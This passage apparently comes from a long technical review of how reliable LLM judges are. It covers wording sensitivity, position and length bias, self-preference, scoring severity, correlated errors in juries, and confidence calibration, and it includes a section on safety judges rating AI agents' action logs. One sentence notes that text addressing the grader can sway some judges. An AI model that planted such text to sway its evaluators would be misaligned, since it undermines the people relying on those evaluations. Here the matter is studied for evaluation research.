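Rewording the instructions for a task changes the judge's probabilities. To measure this effect, researchers have to separate it from the variation between reruns of the same prompt. Yagubyan found that a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from only 20 runs, though, so some of those changes could be chance on close pairs.

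Bellibatlu and colleagues built a benchmark from 880 items with human labels and pairs of differently worded instructions for the same decision, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They gave each judge every item four times, twice with each wording. They measured the effect of rewording by subtracting the agreement across wordings from the agreement between identical requests.

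| Task | Permitted answers | Average agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Check a statement's accuracy | yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Pick the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, so the researchers grouped them when calculating uncertainty. With this grouping, only the losses for coherence and accuracy were clearly above two points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. They set that threshold after seeing the first results. The study includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing. If some pairs differ in meaning, the true effect of wording is smaller.

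A noisy judge can look insensitive to wording on this measure. If pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of label k under the two wordings, the expected loss is

½ Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²

A perfectly repeatable judge loses 100 points when its verdict switches from "yes" to "no". A noisy judge whose probability of "yes" drops from 60% to 40% loses only 4, even though its most likely answer has also reversed. The averages in the table therefore exclude judge-task combinations whose identical runs agreed less than 90% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Flash, accessed through DeepSeek's own service, lost 0.2 points on coherence, but its identical runs agreed only 63% of the time. Llama 3 8B, whose identical runs always agreed on that task, lost 33 points.

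*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A model may word a correct answer differently when the prompt changes, and exact-match scoring then marks it wrong. This explanation applies less to judges, because they choose their verdicts from a short list of fixed labels.

#### Rewriting a safety policy

Weng and colleagues tested whether judges can tell a change of wording from a change of meaning. Each judge read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". Some rewrites of the policy only changed the grammar, swapped in synonyms or moved the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each of these preserved the policy's meaning, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it allowed. Another version made the policy more lenient, for example by replacing "any violation"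 with "clear and significant violations".

| Judge | Identical runs disagree | Extra changes after equivalent rewrites | Changes after switching from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |

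The third column shows what remains after subtracting rerun noise. Rewrites changed 7–9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, but most of those changes would probably have happened without the rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, by contrast, rarely change unless the policy changes.

Some rewrites had larger effects than average. Moving the exceptions to the front changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts, and a grammatical rewrite changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's. In one case, an agent had republished public-health material, which humans labeled "safe" under both a strict and a lenient standard. DeepSeek answered "safe" in three identical runs and again after a grammatical rewrite. But when "is prohibited from" replaced "must not", it answered "unsafe" and cited the agent's failure to check the copyright.

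Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes in a policy as to meaningful ones, but their figures suggest a milder conclusion. Making the policy more lenient changed at least four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did, and 515 of the 516 changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. The judges do follow the policy's content, though a few percent of individual verdicts also depend on its layout or phrasing, which could matter when two agents have similar safety scores.

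They also report that 18–43% of verdict changes were "unreasonable", meaning that an equivalent rewrite changed the verdict on a clear-cut item. This share includes changes that an identical rerun could also have produced. It is 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though equivalent rewrites changed no more of that judge's verdicts than identical reruns did.

### Changing the answer format

A judge can answer yes or no, choose between two answers, or give a score. A scale with more points has more boundaries between labels, so a small shift in the probabilities is more likely to change the verdict. To test how much this made coherence ratings unstable, Bellibatlu and colleagues counted scores of 4 and 5 as "high" and 1 to 3 as "low". The loss from rewording fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the original disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

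That calculation regroups the judges' existing ratings. The result might differ if the judges had to choose "high" or "low" from the start, or if the cut-off were at another point on the scale. Still, if the decision is only whether to accept a summary, a five-point scale probably adds instability without much benefit.

Yagubyan also had the same two judges score each answer separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The two answers in a pair differed by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet when the judges compared the answers directly, they often picked the same winner in nearly every run. A single answer's score typically varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so one run that gives an 8 and a 9 doesn't reliably show which answer is better.

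Yagubyan concludes that direct comparison exaggerates small or nonexistent differences. That may be true for some pairs, but the small gap between the separate scores doesn't show that the preference is spurious. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which leaves little room on the scale to express a difference, and Zheng and colleagues noted that separate scores can miss subtle differences.

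Some formats also produce more unusable replies. Weng and colleagues asked for verdicts in JSON, and Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed text for 153 of 735 equivalent rewrites. The table's figure of 7.6 points excludes these replies, and it rises to 26.6 points if each one is counted as a changed verdict.

### Circular preferences

Pairwise verdicts can contradict one another even if the judge gives the same verdict on each pair every time. A judge might prefer summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits all three verdicts. This can happen by chance when the summaries are about equally good, or because the judge gives weight to different qualities in different comparisons.

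In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) looked for such cycles in four older judges' comparisons of news summaries. The judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles on four criteria, such as fluency and relevance. Depending on the judge and criterion, 33–67% of articles had at least one cycle, but only 0.8–4.1% of triples of summaries formed one. With random verdicts, 25% of triples would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

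The percentage of articles with a cycle is large mostly because each article's eight summaries form 56 triples, any of which could be circular. If each triple had an independent 0.8% chance of being circular, 36% of articles would contain at least one cycle. Llama 3.1 70B, which had a 0.8% rate on coherence, produced cycles in 33% of articles. Comparing more summaries per article would raise the share even if the judge stayed the same.

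Cycles do seem to cluster on some articles for other judges. On coherence, 4.1% of Mistral Small's triples were circular overall, but 30.4% were circular on its worst article, slightly more than expected from random verdicts. An overall ranking of the summarization systems can still be useful because it averages over many articles, but the ranking for a single article with many cycles deserves much less trust. Gupta and Kumar tried algorithms that repair cycles before ranking the systems, but these agreed with human rankings no more consistently than counting wins did.

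### Why a repeatable judge can still be wrong

Test-retest reliability measures how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when an identical request is repeated. A judge that always picks the first answer has perfect test-retest reliability, but it fails the swap test on every pair, and it is right only 50% of the time on a benchmark where the correct answer comes first in half the pairs.

Qwen 3 8B comes closest to this among the judges Norman and colleagues tested. On MT-Bench, its identical runs agreed 99.2% of the time, more than any other judge's, but it also had the highest flip rate. Its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29. Norman and colleagues recommend checking for position bias whenever test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, although the check seems just as useful below that level.

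A badly built benchmark can hide this inconsistency. The first version of *JudgeSense*, since withdrawn, put the correct answer first in every pair, so a judge that always answered "A" would have scored perfectly on both accuracy and stability. The current version presents every pair in both orders.

An absence of cycles doesn't establish validity either. A judge that always chose the longer answer would produce a consistent ranking, pass the swap test and give the same verdict every time.

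If each item has one correct label, a judge that changes its verdict on an item must be making mistakes, because at most one of two conflicting verdicts can be right. If two identical runs disagree on 10% of items, their average error rate must be at least 5%. High accuracy therefore requires repeatability, but a repeatable judge can still be wrong.

### What repeated runs and order averaging can fix

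Repeating a request and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation. The table shows the chance that a majority vote matches the verdict the judge gives most often on an item, assuming two labels and independent runs.

| Share of runs giving the most common verdict | 1 run | 3 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 92% |
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 63% |

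A majority vote needs fewer runs to settle on items whose verdicts were already fairly stable than on close ones. Yagubyan found the same pattern by drawing smaller samples from the 50 runs. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time on average, and it took 11 runs to match it 95% of the time. For the 15 less stable pairs, it took 15 runs to reach even 90%. Since each run costs money, it may be better to repeat only the items on which the first few runs disagree.

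However, the most common verdict may be wrong. If a judge gives an item the wrong label in 70% of runs, a majority vote over 11 runs raises the chance of error on that item to 92%. Yagubyan calls verdicts that differ from the majority "incorrect", but the experiment had no correct labels to compare them with, so it measures only how many runs are needed for a stable verdict.

Haldar and Hockenmaier compared voting with human labels. On SummaC, a majority vote over three runs raised Qwen 3's balanced accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6%, and the other two judges gained 2.3 and 2.5 points. Turning off sampling lowered balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average single run. They describe this as a trade-off between repeatability and performance, but the drops are no larger than the usual variation between runs, so turning off sampling may not reduce accuracy.

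Voting over several runs can improve on temperature zero when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. At temperature zero, the judge follows only one line of reasoning, which may not lead to the verdict that most lines of reasoning would. Voting can find that verdict. If the judge outputs a single label without reasoning, voting has no such advantage, because the majority vote over many runs at temperature 1 converges on the most probable label, which temperature zero gives in one run.

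Running both orders can remove position bias, but repeating a request in one order can't, because every run has the same bias. In the simple model above, averaging the log-odds for the same answer across the two orders cancels b and leaves d, the judge's preference for the content. If the judge returns only labels, the usual approach is to accept a verdict when the same answer wins in both orders and record a tie otherwise. A judge that always picks the first answer then ties every pair, which at least shows that it has no useful preference.

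Randomizing the order across a benchmark is cheaper because each pair needs only one request. It stops position bias from systematically favouring one model, but individual verdicts still depend on which answer came first.

Averaging verdicts over several equivalent prompts could also reduce the instability caused by wording, but Weng and colleagues leave open whether it would do so without lowering accuracy. Averaging can't correct a mistake that every version of the prompt produces.

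None of these methods removes errors that a judge makes every time. If a judge consistently accepts a false claim because it sounds plausible, it will accept the claim in either position and in all eleven runs. Voting over three runs lowered Qwen 3's balanced error rate on SummaC from 20.6% to 19.4%, so most of its errors were not random variation that three runs could remove.

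## Which mistakes do judges repeat, and do several judges cancel them out?

A judge repeats a mistake when it draws the boundary between two labels in a different place from the people who labelled the data. If teachers pass essays worth at least 60 points but a judge passes only those worth at least 70, the judge will fail an essay worth 65 every time it is run. The judge's boundary can also depend on something the teachers ignore. A judge that passes essays at 60 points, but in effect adds five points for each paragraph of padding, will pass a 50-point essay with two such paragraphs.

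*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates biases of this kind from ordinary errors. A judge is biased if its verdicts change systematically with an irrelevant feature of the answers, such as length, when their quality stays the same. A judge that accepts "the square root of 36 is 7" because it missed the mistake has made an ordinary error. A test for bias therefore has to hold quality fixed and vary one other feature, as the swap test does for position.

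### Style and length

Recent studies seem to disagree about whether judges still favour long, elaborate answers. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011 for every judge. They suggest that length has become a much smaller problem since 2023, but caution that they used one set of instructions and switched off several models' reasoning.

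Results differed on RM-Bench, which presents right and wrong answers in three styles. Li and colleagues ran 500 of its prompts. JEV chose the right answer 85.4% of the time when both answers had the same style, but only 76.6% of the time when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model, scored 70.6% on the pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer.

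Weaker ability only partly explains JEV's lower accuracy. On chat questions, JEV trailed GPT-6 by 9.1 points when the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one, but beat it by 10.1 points when the right answer was more elaborate. A preference for elaborate answers would produce both results.

Zhou and colleagues built a similar test, JudgeBiasBench, from pairs of answers labelled with human preferences. To test for length bias, they had a language model shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one, changing as little else as possible. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better. The table shows how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong after three kinds of edit, though the judges tested are no longer current.

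| Judge | Worse answer longer | Worse answer better formatted | Worse answer cites authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 12.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 3.1% |

These percentages probably include some ordinary instability, because verdicts also changed in the other direction. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude changed 384 verdicts from correct to wrong and 291 from wrong to correct. Its accuracy fell by 2.1 points, compared with 4.5 for o4-mini and 21.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

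The difference in design explains much of the disagreement with Norman and colleagues. They used natural pairs, in which the longer answer may be better or worse and a clear difference in quality often decides the verdict. A preference for elaborate answers causes the most errors when the worse answer is the more elaborate one, and both RM-Bench and JudgeBenchBias create such pairs deliberately. One judge, JEV, produced both results. On JudgeBench pairs of unequal length, it picked the longer answer 46% of the time, when the longer answer was correct in 50% of cases. It showed no sign of favouring longer answers there, yet it loses 8.8 points on RM-Bench. RM-Bench also varies detail and formatting, whose effects a measure of length alone can miss.

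The correlations that Norman and colleagues report are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, a judge with no length preference would typically show a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02, positive or negative, by chance alone, yet 17 of the 21 values are below 0.005. If longer answers on MT-Bench tend to be better, even an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation. The values may be so small because each pair appeared in both orders and the calculation let the two orders cancel out. They are therefore weak evidence that length no longer matters.

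The direction of length bias also varies between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three favoured the longer version, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). All five usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete, so a blanket penalty for length would introduce new errors.

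Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these biases. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, two reward models scored 83.0% and 83.1% on the original pairs, but the edits overturned 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's. Text that addresses the grader can also change some judges' verdicts.

### Preference for a model's own answers

A judge may be biased towards its own answers, but often voting for them doesn't prove that it is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model whose answers are always better than a much weaker model's is right to prefer its own every time.

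*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by holding the answer fixed. It compares the rank a judge gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge, including those whose answers rarely came first, ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did. The gap remained after the analysis accounted for answer order and how generously each judge scores. Outside judges moving their own answers up the ranking could explain part of the gap, but that would also be self-preference.

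Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of judges' bias toward their own answers. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own answers. It therefore seems safer to use a judge from a different family than to rely on hiding names.

In contrast, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared in a blind test once they controlled for quality and for how harshly each judge scored, leaving a small effect in the opposite direction. Their judges scored selections instead of generated text, and a selection has no writing style, so the two results are compatible if self-preference comes mainly from the way a model writes. When the selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's,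 regardless of who had made them.

Judges may favor their own outputs because a model's own text is usually easy for it to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by comparing outputs that are about equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable outputs, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on programming problems and 1.03 on health conversations, where 1 means no self-preference. Predictability therefore can't fully explain the self-preference on programming problems.

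### Harsher and milder scoring

Two judges can agree on which texts are better and still give them very different scores. Rasch models, which come from educational testing, separate a rater's severity from the quality of the texts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one for summaries rated from 1 to 5:

log(probability of level c + 1 / probability of level c) = quality − severity − criterion difficulty − threshold

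Each summary has a quality, and each rater has a severity. Criterion difficulty reflects how much harder it is to get high scores on some criteria than on others, and the threshold reflects how hard it is to move from level c to the next. If one judge is one unit more severe than another, its odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring levels are 2.7 times lower for every summary. In a pairwise comparison, the same severity applies to both answers and cancels out.

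*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how severely LLM judges scored 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which scores essays from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it. On another essay collection, two trained human raters differed in average severity by 0.7–1.0% of the scale, while the LLM judges' averages spanned 15–33% of it.

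A correlation with human scores can't reveal this problem, because subtracting 189 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Severity matters little when one judge ranks several models, but it matters a lot when a score must reach a pass mark or when someone replaces the judge halfway through a project. A labelled sample lets researchers estimate the offset and subtract it, but the study found that the offset can vary with essay quality, so subtracting one number doesn't always work.

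Severity also affects yes-or-no labels. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed nine LLMs on a scale calibrated with human ratings of hateful comments, and all nine labeled comments hateful more readily than the median human rater. Models from the same provider sometimes differed widely, so a judge's severity is hard to predict from its provider.

### Rating conventions that the instructions leave out

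Some of these offsets may arise because human raters know things that the written criteria don't mention. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, JEV and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast, relatively cheap LLMs: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Seven of the paper's nine datasets use ordinal criteria, whose answers are ordered levels such as 1 to 5.

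The largest offsets appeared on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by school students learning English. JEV matched the human level on 13.4% of ratings, and 99.5% of its errors were too low. The LLM judges matched it on 14.1–29.8%, while two trained raters matched each other on 51.4%. Yet JEV ranked the essays about as well as a single rater did. Raising every rating by one level increased exact matches for JEV and the LLM judges to between 46.8% and 59.6%. These figures are slightly inflated because Rao and Callison-Burch chose the shift on the same essays, but they show that much of the error came from a misplaced boundary between levels.

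The grammar scale describes level 3 as "some errors" and level 2 as "many errors", without defining how many errors count as many. Trained raters know what is normal for English learners, but the judges had only the descriptions. Both raters gave one essay a 2 for grammar, while JEV and all three LLMs gave it a 1.

A better test of this explanation is to keep the instructions fixed and change the texts. Two of the datasets use the same wording for rating how engaging a chatbot's reply is on a three-level scale. JEV and the LLM judges scored replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low on one dataset, but only 0.01 to 0.31 too low on the other. Human raters used the top level for 59.4% of ratings on the first dataset and 34.7% on the second. They may have rated each reply relative to the others in its dataset, although the instructions didn't mention doing so.

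This explanation is tentative, because Rao and Callison-Burch inferred it from the errors and didn't test whether adding the missing conventions would help. Judges may simply tend to avoid the top levels. It is also unclear why the Decider, which received the same ELLIPSE instructions, matched the human level on 47.1–51.0% of ratings without any shift, since nothing disclosed about its training explains it.

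Sometimes the judges may be right and the convention may be questionable. One answer claimed that an SD card needs no power supply. Two of three raters called the answer entirely accurate and the third called it mostly accurate, while JEV and all three LLMs called it only partially accurate.

### When judges share their mistakes

If every judge lacks the same convention, adding more judges won't supply it. Rao and Callison-Burch found that JEV and the LLM judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven ordinal datasets. Average weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.11 to 0.35 higher among judges than between judges and labels. Noisy labels could cause part of this gap, so Rao and Callison-Burch also checked whether judges gave the same wrong answers.

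They took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each ordinal dataset, 84 in total, and checked how the three LLMs had rated the same items. Of the 252 LLM verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. Two judges with a similar offset would often agree anyway, so they calculated the expected overlap from how often each LLM gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. If errors were otherwise independent, 50.3% of the verdicts would have repeated JEV's. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%.

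Some of these confident errors may not be errors. Six of the seven datasets have several raters per item, and the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 confident errors from those datasets. But the LLMs also shared JEV's errors where people agreed. In a separate sample of 12 confident errors on medical replies, the physicians were unanimous on 11, and the LLMs gave the same answer as JEV in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with the 10 expected if their errors were independent. Shared errors also limit how much accuracy improves when a cheap judge passes uncertain cases to a stronger one.

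#### The arithmetic of a majority vote

A majority vote corrects a mistake only if most of the judges avoid it. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three judges always err on the same items, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

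The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together, and real judges are in between. The table uses a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of a correct vote vary from item to item.

| Correlation of errors | Accuracy of three 80% judges voting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.39 | 82.6% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% |
| 1 | 80.0% |

Most of the benefit has gone by a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured among nine judges from seven model families. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

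effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 provide 2.2 effective votes (9 / 4.13). An unlimited number of such judges would provide only about 2.6 (1 / 0.391).

### Do juries of different models help?

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested juries that sampled one model several times and juries that combined different models. With Qwen3 1.7B on LLMBar, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This result is a poor example of the benefit of voting, because adding independent votes from a judge that is right less than half the time should lower accuracy, to about 43% with five. Voting barely changed the result because the correlation between the votes' errors was 0.94 or higher.

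In the same experiment, repeated votes from the much more accurate MiniMax models still had error correlations of 0.66–0.71. Across the single-model juries on LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent errors differed from the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 for the beta-binomial model. Juries of different models were also less accurate than predicted under independence.

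Kohli tested mixed juries on RewardBench and on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with 100 human labels. In the table, "best judge" means the one that did best on each dataset.

| Dataset | Nine-judge majority | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
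| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. On MNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correlated errors of any pair, at 0.60, while pairs from the same company averaged about 0.44. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

The accuracy predicted for independent judges is an unrealistic target. Kohli accounted for difficulty by grouping items by how much people disagreed on them, but an item can be clear to people and still hard for every model. Comparing a jury only with its best member is also unfair, because finding that member requires labelled data. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the jury beat a randomly chosen judge by about 4.5 points on average.

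In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed every individual judge, even though their correlated errors made them equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt. Family made less difference in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove their shared errors.

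Rao and Callison-Burch found no jury significantly more accurate than the best single judge on the same dataset. On ELLIPSE, the median rating of the three LLMs was 12.8 points less accurate than the best judge. The median also matched JEV's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 confident errors.

Treating judges as independent can make a result look more certain than it is. Ten judges that each compare the same 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but with 3.5 effective votes per pair, these carry about as much information as 350 independent votes. A confidence interval that treats all 1,000 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

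#### Weighting the jurors

Giving better judges more weight helped little in Kohli's tests. One method weighted each judge by its accuracy on labelled items. Another, Dawid-Skene, estimated each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without using labels. On every dataset, both methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if judges erred independently. A third method, which based the weights on the correlations between judges, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

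In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues propose BT-σ, a method for juries that compare pairs of texts. It extends the Bradley-Terry model, the formula also used to turn reward-model scores into preference probabilities, by adding a reliability parameter for each judge. BT-σ estimates these parameters together with the texts' scores, and gives more influence to judges whose choices fit the ranking better. It needs no human labels and consistently beat simple averaging on benchmarks of generated text.

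Weighting judges without labels can mislead when most of them share a bias. If four of five judges favour padded answers, they will tend to agree with each other, and the judge that ignores padding will look unreliable. This may partly explain why Dawid-Skene lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. The reliability estimates in BT-σ correlate strongly with how well a judge avoids circular preferences, but a biased judge can avoid them too.

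With human labels, jurors can be chosen by which items they get wrong. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's jury raised accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. Gemini was about as accurate as the average juror, but its errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o. The estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 labelled items, so checking whether another juror adds anything doesn't require a large dataset.

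## Does a judge know when it is likely to be wrong?

Judges often make the same mistakes, so adding more judges catches only some of the errors. Another approach is to get a confidence figure with each verdict and have a person or a stronger judge check the verdicts with low confidence. This helps only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

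There are four common ways to estimate how likely a verdict such as "unsafe" is to be right.

- **Token probabilities:** The software reads the probability that the model gave to the token "unsafe" when it wrote the verdict. With ratings, it can average over the possible scores, so a judge that gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5 gets a rating of 4.4.
- **Stated confidence:** The prompt asks the judge to write a percentage next to its verdict. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens, but the percentage is generated text like the rest of the reply, and models tend to reuse a few round numbers.
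- **Agreement across samples:** If a judge answers "unsafe" in eight of ten runs, its confidence is 80%. This costs ten times as much as one run.
- **Agreement across models:** Several different judges vote, although shared errors make their agreement less informative than it looks.

People who run a model on their own hardware can also use its internal activity to predict whether a verdict is right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) does this with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal values. The probe was better calibrated than stated confidence or repeated sampling and needed about a tenth of the computation.

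Token probabilities are hard to interpret when a judge reasons before its verdict, because they reflect only the line of reasoning it wrote. Suppose a judge's reasoning leads to "A" 70% of the time and to "B" 30% of the time, and the judge then writes the matching label with 99% probability. A single run will show 99% confidence in either "A" or "B", although the overall probability of "A" is about 70%. Running the judge many times and counting its verdicts would give an estimate of that overall probability.

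Many providers no longer return token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what the main APIs offered up to March 2026.

| Models | Token probabilities | Most alternatives shown per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | yes | 20 |
| o1, GPT-5 | no | |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | in some configurations | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | |
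| All Claude models | no | |

For the recent GPT models, the restriction seems to depend on reasoning. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that reasoning models don't support token probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who had switched reasoning off got probabilities for ordinary text but an empty list when requesting JSON in a fixed format, which is how many judges return their verdicts. GPT-6 Astra probably has similar limits, since LiteLLM, a common interface to different providers' models, describes its API as behaving like that of the GPT-5 reasoning models. For most current reasoning models, that leaves stated confidence and repeated sampling as ways to estimate how likely a judge is to be wrong.

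### Measuring calibration

A judge is calibrated if its verdicts at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it is from this. It sorts verdicts into groups (bins) by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

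The table shows 100 verdicts from an invented judge.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |

The ECE is 10.5 points. This judge is overconfident, with an average confidence of 83.5% and an accuracy of 73%.

ECE depends on how the groups are drawn, because opposite errors within a group can cancel. If half the verdicts in a group have 71% confidence and are right 91% of the time, and the other half have 79% confidence and are right 59% of the time, both averages are 75% and the gap is zero. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, therefore rely mainly on the Brier score, which needs no groups:

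Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A wrong verdict at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum, while a wrong one at 60% adds 0.36. The expected score is lowest when the stated confidence equals the verdict's true chance of being right, so a judge can't improve its expected score by overstating its confidence.

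The judge in the table has a Brier score of 0.205. Replacing its confidences with the true accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% would lower the score to 0.191. A judge that gave 73% confidence to every verdict would score 0.197, which is better than the original, and have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which verdicts to check.

### Ranking the errors

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates correct verdicts from errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means every error has lower confidence than every correct verdict, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The judge in the table scores only 0.60, since 10 of its 27 errors are in the most confident group.

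*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a blog post from the machine learning conference ICLR, gives an example in which the ranking is good but the percentages are wrong. A classifier's confidence is 90% on half of its items, and it is right on 80% of those. Its confidence is 70% on the other half, and it is right on 20% of those. Its ECE is 30 points, but its AUROC is 0.80. Accepting only verdicts above 80% confidence raises accuracy from 50% to 80%.

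| Confidence figures | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on the easier half, 70% on the harder half | 30 points | 0.80 |
| 80% on the easier half, 20% on the harder half | 0 | 0.80 |
| 50% on everything | 0 | 0.50 |

Ranking therefore matters more than calibration for choosing which verdicts to check. Calibrated percentages are still useful because they let someone estimate a judge's accuracy, or choose a threshold, without labelled data. Someone who trusted the first row's percentages and wanted at least 70% accuracy would accept every verdict, but only half of them would be correct.

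### Why training can make a model overconfident

A base model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest on average when the probabilities match the true frequencies, so it encourages calibration.

Instruction tuning then trains the model on example answers, usually one per request. If training repeats a small set of examples several times, the probability the model assigns to those answers can rise faster than its accuracy on new questions.

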